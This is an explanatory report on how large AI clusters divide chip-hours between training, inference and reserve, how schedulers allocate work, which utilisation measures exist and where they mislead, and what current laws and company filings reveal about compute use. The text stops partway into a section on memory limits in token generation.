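# Reporting how large AI clusters are used: workload allocation, utilisation and the protection of scheduling methods

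## How large AI clusters share chips between workloads

An AI cluster is a large pool of specialised chips that one operator runs as a single resource. At any moment, some chips are training new models, some are answering users' requests, and some are on standby in case demand jumps or a machine fails. The operator also splits the pool between its own teams and outside customers. A regulator who wants to know the proportions depends on the operator's reports. The operator takes these figures from the records of its scheduler, the software that determines which job runs on which chips, when, and at whose expense.

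### Chips, clusters and chip-hours

The chips are accelerators, processors that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A server typically holds eight GPUs, and a fast network connects the servers into a cluster.

AI clusters vary widely in size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of one pre-training cluster, describes 63 servers with a total of 504 GPUs. *Colossus 2*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, lists that site as equivalent to about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, a common unit of comparison. By Epoch AI's count, the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

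The natural unit for dividing up a pool of chips is the chip-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour, whether or not it does any work. A thousand chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day. Counting jobs instead would badly misrepresent how the chips are shared. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a scheduler from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, reports that in clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, over 90% of jobs use fewer than eight chips but together take less than 10% of the chip time. Jobs on 256 chips or more take over half. Because chips differ in performance, chip-hours on different models are not equivalent and a report that adds them together combines unlike quantities. The scheduler sets separate quotas for each GPU model for this reason.

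### What each kind of work demands

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference runs a model to produce outputs without changing the weights.

Pre-training builds a model from scratch. *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), a Copenhagen Economics study for Amazon's cloud business, ranks it as the most computationally intensive kind of work, ahead of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model and usually needs fewer chips for a shorter time. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in lockstep. Each group of chips processes its own slice of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups must pool their results to complete each step, so a single slow link or failed server can hold up the whole job. Because no user is waiting for an answer, the priority is steady throughput over weeks, along with enough memory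 to hold the weights and the intermediate results of each step.

The network limits where such a job can run. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. Splitting a single layer's arithmetic over several chips produces heavy, delay-sensitive traffic, which Meta keeps inside one zone of a building. Pooling results between groups of chips tolerates distance better because the chips can keep calculating while the data travels, so Meta lets that traffic cross between buildings. Cross-building traffic made up 11.3% of the total. Usage figures compiled building by building would therefore split a single training job across several figures.

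Reinforcement learning is a form of training that includes a good deal of inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a checker or another model scores them. The training software uses the scores to adjust the weights, and the updated model generates the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts took up 49% of the average training step on one workload and 58% on a variant with longer chains of reasoning, and it cites other studies with shares from 70% to over 90%. During a rollout the chips run the same software that serves users, but the trainer has the whole batch of tasks from the start and can arrange them as it likes. Where the update has to wait for the full batch, it can't start until the slowest attempt finishes. The loop as a whole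 counts as training because it changes the weights, but readings from one chip during a rollout could easily be mistaken for inference.

Live inference is work done while someone waits for the answer. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, sells it at several service levels. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two illustrative targets: the first piece of the answer should arrive within two seconds at the median for short inputs, or within four seconds under a looser standard. Memory matters as much as arithmetic, because the chips hold both the model's weights and a working store for every open request (the "KV cache"), which grows with the length and number of conversations. Demand comes in bursts. At Tencent, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Valve* that chips swing between idle and fully busy. They attribute low average use to operators provisioning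 for the peak to keep response times down.

Batch inference, such as processing a million documents overnight, is the same computation as real-time inference, but the customer can wait minutes or hours for the results. The operator can therefore run the work wherever chips are free.

Chip makers have begun to design for the differences between training and inference. Google announced separate TPUs for the two in April 2026. According to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the training chip has more computing throughput and faster links between chips, and Google can join 9,600 of these chips in one unit. The inference chip has more memory bandwidth and shorter delays. Both chips can run either kind of work, so a list of an operator's chip types is not enough to establish what the operator uses them for.

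### Owners, providers, developers and customers

A single chip-hour can involve four parties. The chip owner has bought the hardware, and the cloud provider runs it and rents it out. The AI developer trains models on it or offers them as a service, and the end customer sends the requests. The tenant is the party whose work occupies the chips, and may be internal (part of the operator's organisation) or external (a customer).

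One company often fills several of these roles. Meta, for example, owns its chips, runs its private cloud and develops its models. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and uses some of them, while Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection use others. When a bank's employees query a model that Anthropic runs on rented chips, either Anthropic or the bank could be considered the tenant, so a reporting rule has to specify which one counts.

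Rented chips also tend to be scheduled twice. The provider assigns a block of servers to the developer, and the developer's software divides the block between training and inference. Google, for example, offers TPU customers direct access to the hardware. Such a provider can report how many chip-hours it rented out and to whom, but it may have no record of what the developer used them for.

### A scheduler through one day

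Sharing a cluster between workloads predates the AI boom. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa et al., 2015) describes a system that ran hundreds of thousands of jobs by screening them at admission, packing them tightly onto machines and committing more capacity than the machines had. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang et al., 2024) describes Meta's scheduler for training work, which manages the queue, allocates machines, and starts and monitors the software on them.

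ZTE's scheduler, Kant, handles training and inference together, and ZTE has published enough of its rules to follow a job through a day. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for the clock times. It analyses a month of records from an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs.

Suppose a team submits a fine-tuning job for 256 chips. The Kant scheduler places it in the queue of the team's tenant and checks the tenant's quota for that GPU model. A tenant may borrow other tenants' unused quota in shared mode, but not in isolated mode. A job within quota moves to the cluster-wide queue, which Kant orders by priority and submission time, with job size as a tiebreaker. Kant then checks whether 256 suitable chips are free, because a distributed training job written for 256 chips cannot start on 200.

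If too few chips are free for a large job, the job waits. To keep the free chips from standing idle in the meantime, the Kant scheduler uses them to run smaller jobs from further back in the queue, a practice known as backfill. Once the large job has waited past a set threshold, Kant interrupts the smaller jobs and gives their chips to the large one. At Alibaba, tasks that needed eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as tasks that needed one.

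The Kant scheduler packs training jobs onto servers that are already partly full, which keeps whole servers free for large jobs. But it spreads the copies of a small live service across different servers in a dedicated zone, so that one failure does not take the service down.

Four organisations that shared one type of GPU in the Alibaba cluster all had their highest demand between 10:00 and midnight. When demand rises, the operator takes chips back from "spot" tasks to run high-priority work, which at Alibaba includes live inference and large-model training. Spot tasks run at a steep discount on the condition that the operator may evict them. Their eviction rate reached 93.53% between 10:00 and noon and fell to 2.31% off-peak. Cloud platforms typically give spot tasks a short grace period, such as 30 seconds, before evicting them.

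Kant interrupts jobs for three reasons: a higher-priority job needs the chips, a tenant wants back quota it had lent, or a backfilled job has to make way. MAST uses quotas for each priority level. A Meta team that has used up its quota can keep submitting jobs, but they run at the lowest priority. Before MAST interrupts one of these jobs, it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the job's state from which the work can resume. The evicted spot tasks at Alibaba had no checkpoint. Alibaba could not charge for tasks that it stopped before their guaranteed time was up, so a report compiled from invoices would miss the chip-hours those tasks used.

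Clusters also reassign chips on a much shorter cycle. When a live service has received no requests for a set time, such as 60 seconds, ModelLess puts it to sleep, keeping the model's weights in the server's ordinary memory and lending the GPUs to batch or rollout work. When the next request arrives, the platform takes back the GPUs and wakes the model in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a cold start. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of traffic from 1,100 GPUs and found that about 38% of the GPU time could be lent out. This is an upper bound because it assumes unlimited demand for borrowed chips and ignores how models are spread across servers. With the 60-second rule, the live service took back each GPU about 99 times a day, so a snapshot of chip use could be out of date within a minute. Tencent's Valve runs live and offline inference on the same GPU and pauses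 the offline work in under a millisecond. Tencent reports that using Valve on 8,054 GPUs saved the equivalent of 2,170 GPUs.

Operators deliberately leave some capacity unused. The 504-GPU cluster keeps three of its 63 servers spare, just under 5%. Meta builds spare capacity into its clusters to cover single broken machines and power failures that can take tens of thousands of machines offline at once. Google leaves some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*). Among the lightly used services that Ant Group examined, about 3,000 of some 4,000 GPUs received no valid inference traffic. The company kept them deployed for later tests and in case it had to return to an older version. Each of those GPUs still adds 24 chip-hours a day to the total, and an operator could plausibly classify them as inference,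 reserve or idle.

### The outcome and the method

The outcome of scheduling is the number of chip-hours that each tenant and each kind of work received, and the number left idle. The method is the set of rules and forecasts that produced those totals.

The Alibaba paper reports some outcomes and some of the scheduling method. Duan and colleagues give the allocation rate of each GPU model, meaning the share of its chip-hours that the scheduler had assigned to some job. The rate was 84.59% for the A10, 74.34% for the more powerful A100 and 68.11% for the H800. It does not measure how hard the chips worked during those hours. To forecast demand, a model separates each organisation's past use into a trend and a repeating cycle, adds facts about the organisation's business, and estimates a range of likely demand for the hours ahead. The scheduler sets the quota for spot tasks from that forecast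 and from recent evictions and waiting times. When it must interrupt a task, it looks for the least disruptive option.

The team estimated that this method gained about $459,715 a month, which is reason enough for an operator to protect its own method. The team published its code, but the code is probably less sensitive than the forecasts, which describe particular customers. For example, one of the organisations cut its GPU demand by 35.7% at weekends, and a competitor might pay for that information.

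The operator of a 1,000-chip cluster might report that one day's chip-hours were split into 13,000 for training, 6,000 for live inference, 3,000 for batch inference and 2,000 in reserve. Strict priorities, quotas with borrowing or an hourly forecast could all have produced those totals, so they reveal little about the scheduling method. But the totals can't be checked on their own, so a verifier would want the start time, stop time and tenant of every job, and those records reveal much more. With enough timestamps from a Kant cluster, for instance, an outsider could estimate how long a large job has to wait before the scheduler evicts backfilled jobs. Any reporting rule therefore raises the question of whether a verifier can check the outcome while the method stays secret.

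## What laws and company filings already reveal

How much a verifier needs to see depends on the report's purpose. For example, a competition authority needs tenants' names for most of its work, but an energy planner can manage without them. Governments already collect some figures on data centres and AI models, and listed companies publish others. These reporting requirements are meant to serve electricity supply, model safety or shareholders, so they only partly cover how chips are divided between workloads.

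### The figure each purpose needs

Several laws attach duties to an AI model once its training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOPs). The threshold is 10^25 in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in California's frontier AI law. To apply it, a regulator needs the total for one model over its whole development. Chip-hours alone do not give that total, because the conversion takes two more numbers:

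operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × the chip's peak operations per second × the share of that peak the run achieves

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or three days on 100,000 chips. At 20%, the same chip-hours yield half as many operations, so the model stays under the threshold.

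In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) objected that frontier AI laws largely assume that larger pre-training runs produce more advanced models, while developers were turning to "reasoning" at inference time, which uses more computation for each answer. A training threshold does not count that computation. Pre-training still matters, though, and it was the stage that Anthropic chose to delay in November 2026.

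Anthropic's delay in training its next model shows what a verifier would need to check a promised slowdown. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pre-training the model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. He said the company would extend the delay if safety progress fell short by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low.

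Suppose a developer normally gives 40% of its chip-hours to pre-training, 30% to reinforcement learning and experiments, and 30% to inference. It then stops pre-training and moves those chips to reinforcement learning. A report with a single line for training would show 70% both before and during the pause, while one that covered only pre-training would show a fall from 40% to zero. Each would be accurate, but a reader would need both lines to see that the developer had redirected its research effort without reducing it.

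A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pre-training some models and be about to spend the time and compute on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover. That may be true, but it would take an employee who can see the allocation records and is willing to risk their job. A quarterly total would also obscure the pause, because six weeks is less than half a quarter and the total would include ordinary weeks.

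Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. Checking compliance would require a different figure, the inference chip-hours for each model divided by purpose. The chips do the same kind of computation whether a model is writing code for the developer's research team or for a customer. Lifland prefers caps on the compute used for AI research and development. To enforce such a cap, a regulator would have to add up the compute used for training, experiments and the research team's own inference. Amodei's plan includes placing outside evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could inspect the figures without the company publishing them.

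Energy planners need power demand by site and by hour. Workload matters to them because batch jobs and checkpointed training can be moved to another hour, but live inference cannot. Two sites with the same annual consumption could therefore differ greatly in how much they can reduce demand when cold weather strains the grid.

Cloud customers also worry that a provider short of chips will serve its own products first. An authority looking into fair access would start with chip-hours by tenant, internal and external. It would also want waiting times and evictions for each group, because chip-hours alone wouldn't show whether outside customers got their share only at unpopular hours.

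Investors want to know whether the chips earn money. Inference for paying customers brings in revenue now, whereas training is done in the hope of later revenue. Two companies with the same compute costs and sales can be in quite different positions if one uses most of its compute to serve customers and the other uses most of it for research.

### European reporting rules

EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 is the broadest reporting duty in force for data centres. It requires operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report once a year to a European database. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024) lists the items to report, starting with the data centre's name, owner and operator. The trade association EUDCA counts 31 items in its guide to the *energy efficiency directive*: seven on the site and its operation, 18 on energy and sustainability,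 two on server and storage capacity, and four on data traffic. The energy and sustainability items include IT power demand, total consumption, water input and reused waste heat.

The regulation requires companies to report capacity and energy use, but not the number of accelerators, how long they spend working or what kind of work they do. A regulator could derive a crude load figure from the reported data. A site with 10 megawatts of installed IT equipment would use 87,600 megawatt-hours in a year at full power, so if its equipment used 61,320, the average load was 70%. But a chip that holds a model in memory while it waits for requests also draws power, and the total includes ordinary servers and storage. In a colocation site, where customers bring their own machines, the company that files the report may not know what those machines run.

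The public sees less than the Commission does. The database releases the reported figures in aggregated form. The underlying directive separately requires each site to publish a shorter list of information about its energy performance and sustainability, subject to trade secret protection.

The European Commission (2026) has drafted a label for data centres as a follow-up to its 2024 regulation, which it describes as a first step towards an EU-wide rating scheme. The label would reuse data that operators already submit, such as the site's name, type, operator and location. The draft annexes grade water use from A, for at most 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, to G, for more than 1.0. Two sites with the same water and electricity use would get the same grade even if one trained models and the other ran them for users.

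Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document, for each model, the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers keep this documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it.

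A model's training compute is a kind of workload figure, but it covers only one model and isn't given as a share of the developer's total compute. The AI Office could learn that a model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train without learning what else the developer's chips did in those months. The Act's recitals also count the generation of synthetic data towards a model's training compute, whereas a scheduler might well log that work as batch inference. A company could then have two different figures for its training compute, both correct, one for the AI Office and one from its cluster records.

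### American and Chinese rules

The United States came close to requiring regular reports on large clusters. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful models and on large clusters, including each cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. The rule would have covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who acquired or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second. That peak corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Companies would also have had to report their plans for the next six months and answer the bureau's questions about training activity,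 control of the model's weights and safety tests.

Under the proposal, companies would have reported their computing capacity and listed their large training runs every three months. They would not have had to report what share of a cluster each run used, how much capacity went to inference, or the many smaller experiments that together can take up much of a developer's compute. Another Commerce proposal, from January 2024, came closer to covering tenants' workloads. It would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber use. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised either proposal.

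An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government gets access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials can use this access to learn what a finished model can do, but not how its developer uses its chips over time. A developer that spent the preceding year on research it never released would have nothing to hand over for that work.

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before or at release, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The law covers developers based on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, but it does not require them to publish the number of operations. A 2025 Texas law requires customers who want a grid connection of 75 megawatts or more to disclose what backup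 generation they have and whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps planners avoid counting the same future data centre twice.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of public-facing services that can influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and file a description of the service and its algorithm. A 2025 action plan from the Chinese industry ministry aims to connect public computing capacity across the country by 2028, so that users can find and obtain it on demand. Such a system would presumably need current data on free capacity, which is closer to an allocation figure than anything in the European database. But the system is meant to match buyers with chips, and data on free capacity shows only how much is unused. It would not reveal how a private developer divides its computing between training and inference.

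These are the rules that obtain, or would have obtained, at least one relevant figure:

| Rule | Capacity | Energy | Utilisation | Workload shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 | IT power, servers, storage | Yes, yearly | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | No | Per model | No | Training total per model, no share |
| US Commerce proposal, September 2024 (never in force) | Large clusters | No | No | Large training runs, no share |
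| Texas law on large connections, 2025 | Requested power | No | No | No |

### What Anthropic and Microsoft tell investors

Company filings contain more recent and sometimes more revealing numbers. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. That works out to about $1.82 of revenue for each dollar of compute and infrastructure expense.

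The ratio is a useful measure of the whole business, but an investor cannot work out from it alone what it costs to serve a customer. Each dollar spent on inference for customers would have brought in $2.60 if inference made up 70% of the expense, and about $6.07 if it made up 30%. In the second case, most of the bill would have been for research that the company could in principle cut. Nobody can convert the total expense to chip-hours without also knowing what Anthropic pays for each kind of chip and how much of the total went on other infrastructure.

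Readers of the filing have also arrived at different totals for future compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also reports plans for the company's own data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two figures probably count different things, since planned spending and contractual commitments need not cover the same agreements or years. But they differ by more than $230 billion despite coming from the same document, so anyone drafting a reporting rule should define "compute" before asking for a figure.

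Microsoft has been more open than most companies about how it decides who gets its chips, but not about how many they get. According to the official transcript of its earnings call on 28 January 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), revenue from Azure, its cloud business, and related services had grown 39% in a year, or 38% after removing currency effects. An analyst suggested that investors were worried about capital spending growing faster than Azure. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied that new capacity goes first to the company's own Copilot products for office work and programming, then to research and product development, and that Azure's customers get the remainder. She said that if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, "the KPI", meaning Azure's growth rate, "would have been over 40".

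This is an unusually direct statement that a provider's internal choices held back what it sold to outsiders, but it is very hard to turn into an allocation figure. "Over 40" has no upper limit, and Hood did not say whether she was comparing it with the 39% or the 38%. To convert the missing growth into a number of GPUs, an analyst would need Azure's revenue in the earlier quarter, the revenue that a GPU brings in, and the date on which each batch of GPUs started work, since a chip that came online in December could add only a few weeks of sales. The statement does establish that the diverted capacity was worth at least a point or so of growth, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity went to Copilot and how much to research.

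Hood also advised investors on the call to read the Azure forecast as a guide to how much capacity Microsoft had allocated to Azure, so the forecast depends on the company's own choices as well as on demand. She credited part of the quarter's growth to efficiency gains that let Microsoft move some capacity to Azure. In three months, Microsoft had added nearly one gigawatt of capacity and spent $37.5 billion on capital projects, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. The company gave investors these figures for capacity but only a ranking for how it divided that capacity.

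Microsoft's accounts separate research from sales to some extent, because compute for research appears among operating expenses. But Microsoft attributed the rise in those expenses to compute capacity and AI staff together, along with a write-down in its games business, so an outsider cannot isolate the spending on compute. Sorting workloads by tenant is no easier. One of Microsoft's busiest workloads is running OpenAI's models on its own chips for its Copilot customers. OpenAI also rents Azure capacity for itself, and accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in contracted sales that Microsoft had yet to deliver. A line in a report for "OpenAI workloads" could mean either arrangement.

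Hood's ranking is not evidence of unfair treatment, though an authority concerned with fair access might find it suspicious. A company may reasonably favour its own products on hardware it bought, and Hood said that customers had already contracted to use many of the GPUs for most of the hardware's useful life. The authority would need to check whether Microsoft delivered what those contracts promised while its own teams expanded. That would take delivery records for each tenant, which an earnings call does not provide.

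### What outsiders have to estimate

Epoch AI has tried to estimate the split between research and inference spending that companies leave out. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), it estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. It also estimated that only a minority of the research money paid for the final training runs of released models, and that the rest went to experiments, other research and unreleased models.

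Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports of OpenAI's spending and its own calculations of what the final runs cost, which depend on assumptions about how many chips each run used and for how long. An error in either assumption would change the calculated cost. The estimate is in dollars, and its research category includes more than training, since researchers also run finished models to test them and produce data. It describes 2024, when OpenAI had far fewer users and a much smaller fleet, so its proportions are not a reliable guide to a developer in late 2026. Still, it suggests that a rule aimed only at the final runs of released models could have missed most of the compute in OpenAI's research budget.

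Outsiders often have to infer even the size of a site. For its data centre directory, Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is visible from above, and its size indicates how much heat it can remove, which limits how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI can estimate the number of chips from that power. This method can't determine what the chips are used for, because the same cooling equipment serves both training runs and chatbots, and the use can change from week to week.

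### The chip-hours that no rule covers

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s at one site in the EU, releases one large model in a year and rents some of the chips to other companies. The European database receives the site's energy use, and the AI Office can ask for the model's training compute. If the model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, with the chips running at 40% of peak, the training used about 35 million chip-hours. This documented training accounts for 4% of the 876 million chip-hours available at the site that year.

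None of these rules requires the developer to account for the other 96% of the chip-hours. Some may have gone to experiments or to a model that the developer abandoned and so never had to document as a product. Others may have served the developer's own researchers, the public or companies that rented chips, and some will have been held in reserve. A regulator can't tell from the existing reports whether outside tenants used half of the site or a tenth of it. It also couldn't detect a six-week pause, because energy use is reported only once a year and the training figure gives the length of the run but not its dates. To obtain any of this information, regulators would need a new rule requiring the operator to account for all 876 million chip-hours.

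## Choosing a measure of utilisation

A rule could require an operator to account for every installed chip-hour without defining which chip-hours count as used. A chip may be waiting for a job, waiting for data or multiplying numbers at close to its top speed. Common measures of utilisation differ in which of these states they count as use.

### One month, three percentages

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 7.2 million installed chip-hours. After faults and maintenance, 6.84 million are available, and the scheduler allocates 6.48 million of those to jobs. The chips are busy, meaning some program is running on them, for 5.76 million chip-hours. While busy, they average 40% model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the arithmetic a model needs divided by the most the chips could do in the same time.

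The operator can truthfully describe this month as 90%, 80% or 32% utilised. Of the installed hours, 90% were allocated and 80% were busy. Multiplying the 80% by the 40% MFU gives 32%, the share of the fleet's theoretical arithmetic capacity that was used for models. Other denominators would give other percentages.

Mixing these figures up can change a legal conclusion. Suppose the whole month went into training one model on H100s, which each perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that rate, the chips would perform 8.3 × 10^24 operations in their busy hours, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A reader who applied the 40% to the installed hours would get 10.4 × 10^24 and wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

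These are the main candidates:

| Measure | Formula | Data source | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | Allocated chip-hours ÷ total chip-hours | Scheduler records | Whether the job is running |
| Device-busy rate | Time with any program running ÷ elapsed time | Chip driver | How much of the chip the program uses |
| Processing-unit activity | Share of time a unit has work loaded, averaged over all units | Hardware counter | Work that is waiting for memory |
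| Matrix-unit activity | Cycles with the matrix units active ÷ all cycles | Hardware counter | Clock speed, pointless arithmetic |
| Memory-bandwidth use | Bytes moved ÷ (time × peak bytes per second) | Hardware counter or calculation | How many users each read serves |
| MFU | Arithmetic the model needs ÷ (time × peak arithmetic rate) | Job logs and a formula | Work that memory limits, errors in the formula |
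| Hardware FLOPs utilisation | Arithmetic the chip performs ÷ (time × peak arithmetic rate) | Formula or hardware counters | Whether the arithmetic was new or repeated |
| Goodput | Time on work the job keeps ÷ elapsed time | Job logs and checkpoints | How fast the work went |
| Power share | Average power ÷ rated power | Power sensors | What the power achieved |

The allocation rate is the easiest measure to collect, because every scheduler has to track which chips it has assigned. It also reflects real activity least closely. The about 3,000 GPUs that Ant Group kept deployed without any valid traffic could all count as allocated. Wongpanich and colleagues point out in their account of Google's fleet that a chip waiting for storage can count as allocated too.

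### How a busy chip can do little arithmetic

Most GPU dashboards show the device-busy rate as "utilisation". Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t*, a page in its management library documentation, defines this rate as the percentage of the last sample period in which "one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is a program that runs on the chip, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second. The definition sets no minimum kernel size, so a kernel that occupies just one of an H100's 132 processing units (streaming multiprocessors) for the whole period produces a reading of 100% while the other 131 are idle.

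The same library reports a "memory" percentage, which is the share of time in which anything was reading or writing the chip's memory. It is easy to misread because it measures neither how full the memory is nor how much data moved.

Nvidia's chips also have finer counters, which Nvidia's *Profiling* describes. One is processing-unit activity, the fraction of time that each unit had work loaded, averaged over all the units. The kernel on one unit out of 132 would score 0.8%. But a reading of 20% could come from a fifth of the units working all the time or from all of them working a fifth of the time. Work that is loaded but waiting for memory still counts as active. Nvidia considers a value of at least 80% necessary for effective use, though not sufficient, and treats a value below 50% as a likely sign of ineffective use.

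Matrix-unit activity is closer to what a regulator would want to know. The matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, multiply blocks of numbers in a single instruction and do nearly all the arithmetic in modern AI models. Their counter records the share of clock cycles in which they were active, but it doesn't reflect changes in clock speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's clock varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz during a sustained multiplication, with a mean of 1,352. Because the matrix units' maximum is 1,830 MHz, the chip would have reached only 74% of its peak even if they had been active in every cycle.

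The Nvidia team therefore multiplies matrix-unit activity by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. This estimates how much of a chip's peak arithmetic rate is being used, without requiring information about the model. In controlled tests the estimate was typically one or two percentage points too high, mainly because the chip pads odd-sized blocks with zeros and multiplies those too.

One of their cases shows what the coarser measures miss. A team training a robot model on 256 H100s had accidentally left a debugging option switched on, which made the chips stop for checks every time they exchanged results and left the matrix units idle for most of each step. Switching the option off raised the measured utilisation by a factor of 2.5. The allocation rate would have been the same before and after, because the job held all 256 chips throughout.

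Counters differ between chip makers, which complicates any rule for a mixed fleet. AMD's *List of Available Metrics*, for example, includes an engine-usage percentage and the total energy a chip has consumed. A requirement that named Nvidia's counters would have to specify equivalents for AMD's chips and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's counters also return blank values while an engineer has paused them to use another diagnostic tool, and a report that treated those blanks as zeros would understate activity. An audit would have to determine whether an outsider can trust the readings.

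### Counting the arithmetic a model needs

MFU starts from the model and ignores the chip's counters. Chowdhery and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in their paper on Google's PaLM model. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) follows their definition: the operations that one pass forwards and backwards through the model requires, however the software carries them out, divided by the time taken and the chips' theoretical peak. For a language model, which reads and writes text in word fragments called tokens, this becomes:

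MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ the chips' combined peak operations per second

In training, each token needs about six operations for every parameter it uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives this figure from two operations in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about twice as many in the backward pass. Attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with each other, adds more operations as the text gets longer. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes 600,000 tokens a second on 1,000 H100s needs 3.6 × 10^17 operations a second out of a possible 10^18, so its MFU is 36%.

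Inference has no backward pass, so the factor of six in the training formula becomes two, as in the formulas in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026). An operator who applied the training formula to inference would report three times the true MFU. This mistake would be easy to make with rollouts, because the operator records them as training.

Hardware FLOPs utilisation also counts arithmetic that the chip repeats. During training, the backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, the chip does about four units of work where the model needs three, so an MFU of 30% corresponds to a hardware figure of 40%. When the software is more selective about what it recomputes, the two figures are nearly equal. In the 2022 paper's largest test, a trillion-parameter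 model reached an MFU of 56.3% and a hardware figure of 57.0%.

Pedersen and colleagues describe a video model whose MFU was 26% by the training software's count and 34% by their counter-based estimate. The software had left out the repeated forward pass, and including it raised the reported MFU to 33%. They treat this as correcting a mistake, but by the 2022 definition 26% was the proper MFU and 33% is a mislabelled hardware figure. A regulator should ask for the MFU as defined in 2022 to learn how much training a model received, but will need the hardware figure to check a report against chip counters.

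Some errors are much larger. A job on 288 GPUs appeared to be among the best in Nvidia's internal fleet, with an MFU of 54.27%, but the counters showed 25.58%. The model compressed its data from a width of 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to specialised sub-networks, and the software had calculated the amount of arithmetic as if the data were still at full width. The correct formula gave an MFU of 18.45%. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to exaggerate. Researchers change their models faster than they update the formulas, which is a good reason to require the formula along with the percentage.

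The peak in the denominator depends on numerical precision, since chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A GB200 has a peak of about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, so a steady 500 trillion is 20% of the first peak and 10% of the second. On a pre-training run with 6,144 of these chips, Nvidia's engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of precisions to 16 bits alone while they looked for faults. The MFU went up even though the chips worked at roughly the same speed, because the 16-bit peak is lower.

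### Why memory limits token generation

A language model first processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, and then generates its answer one token at a time. Arithmetic usually limits the first phase and memory the second.

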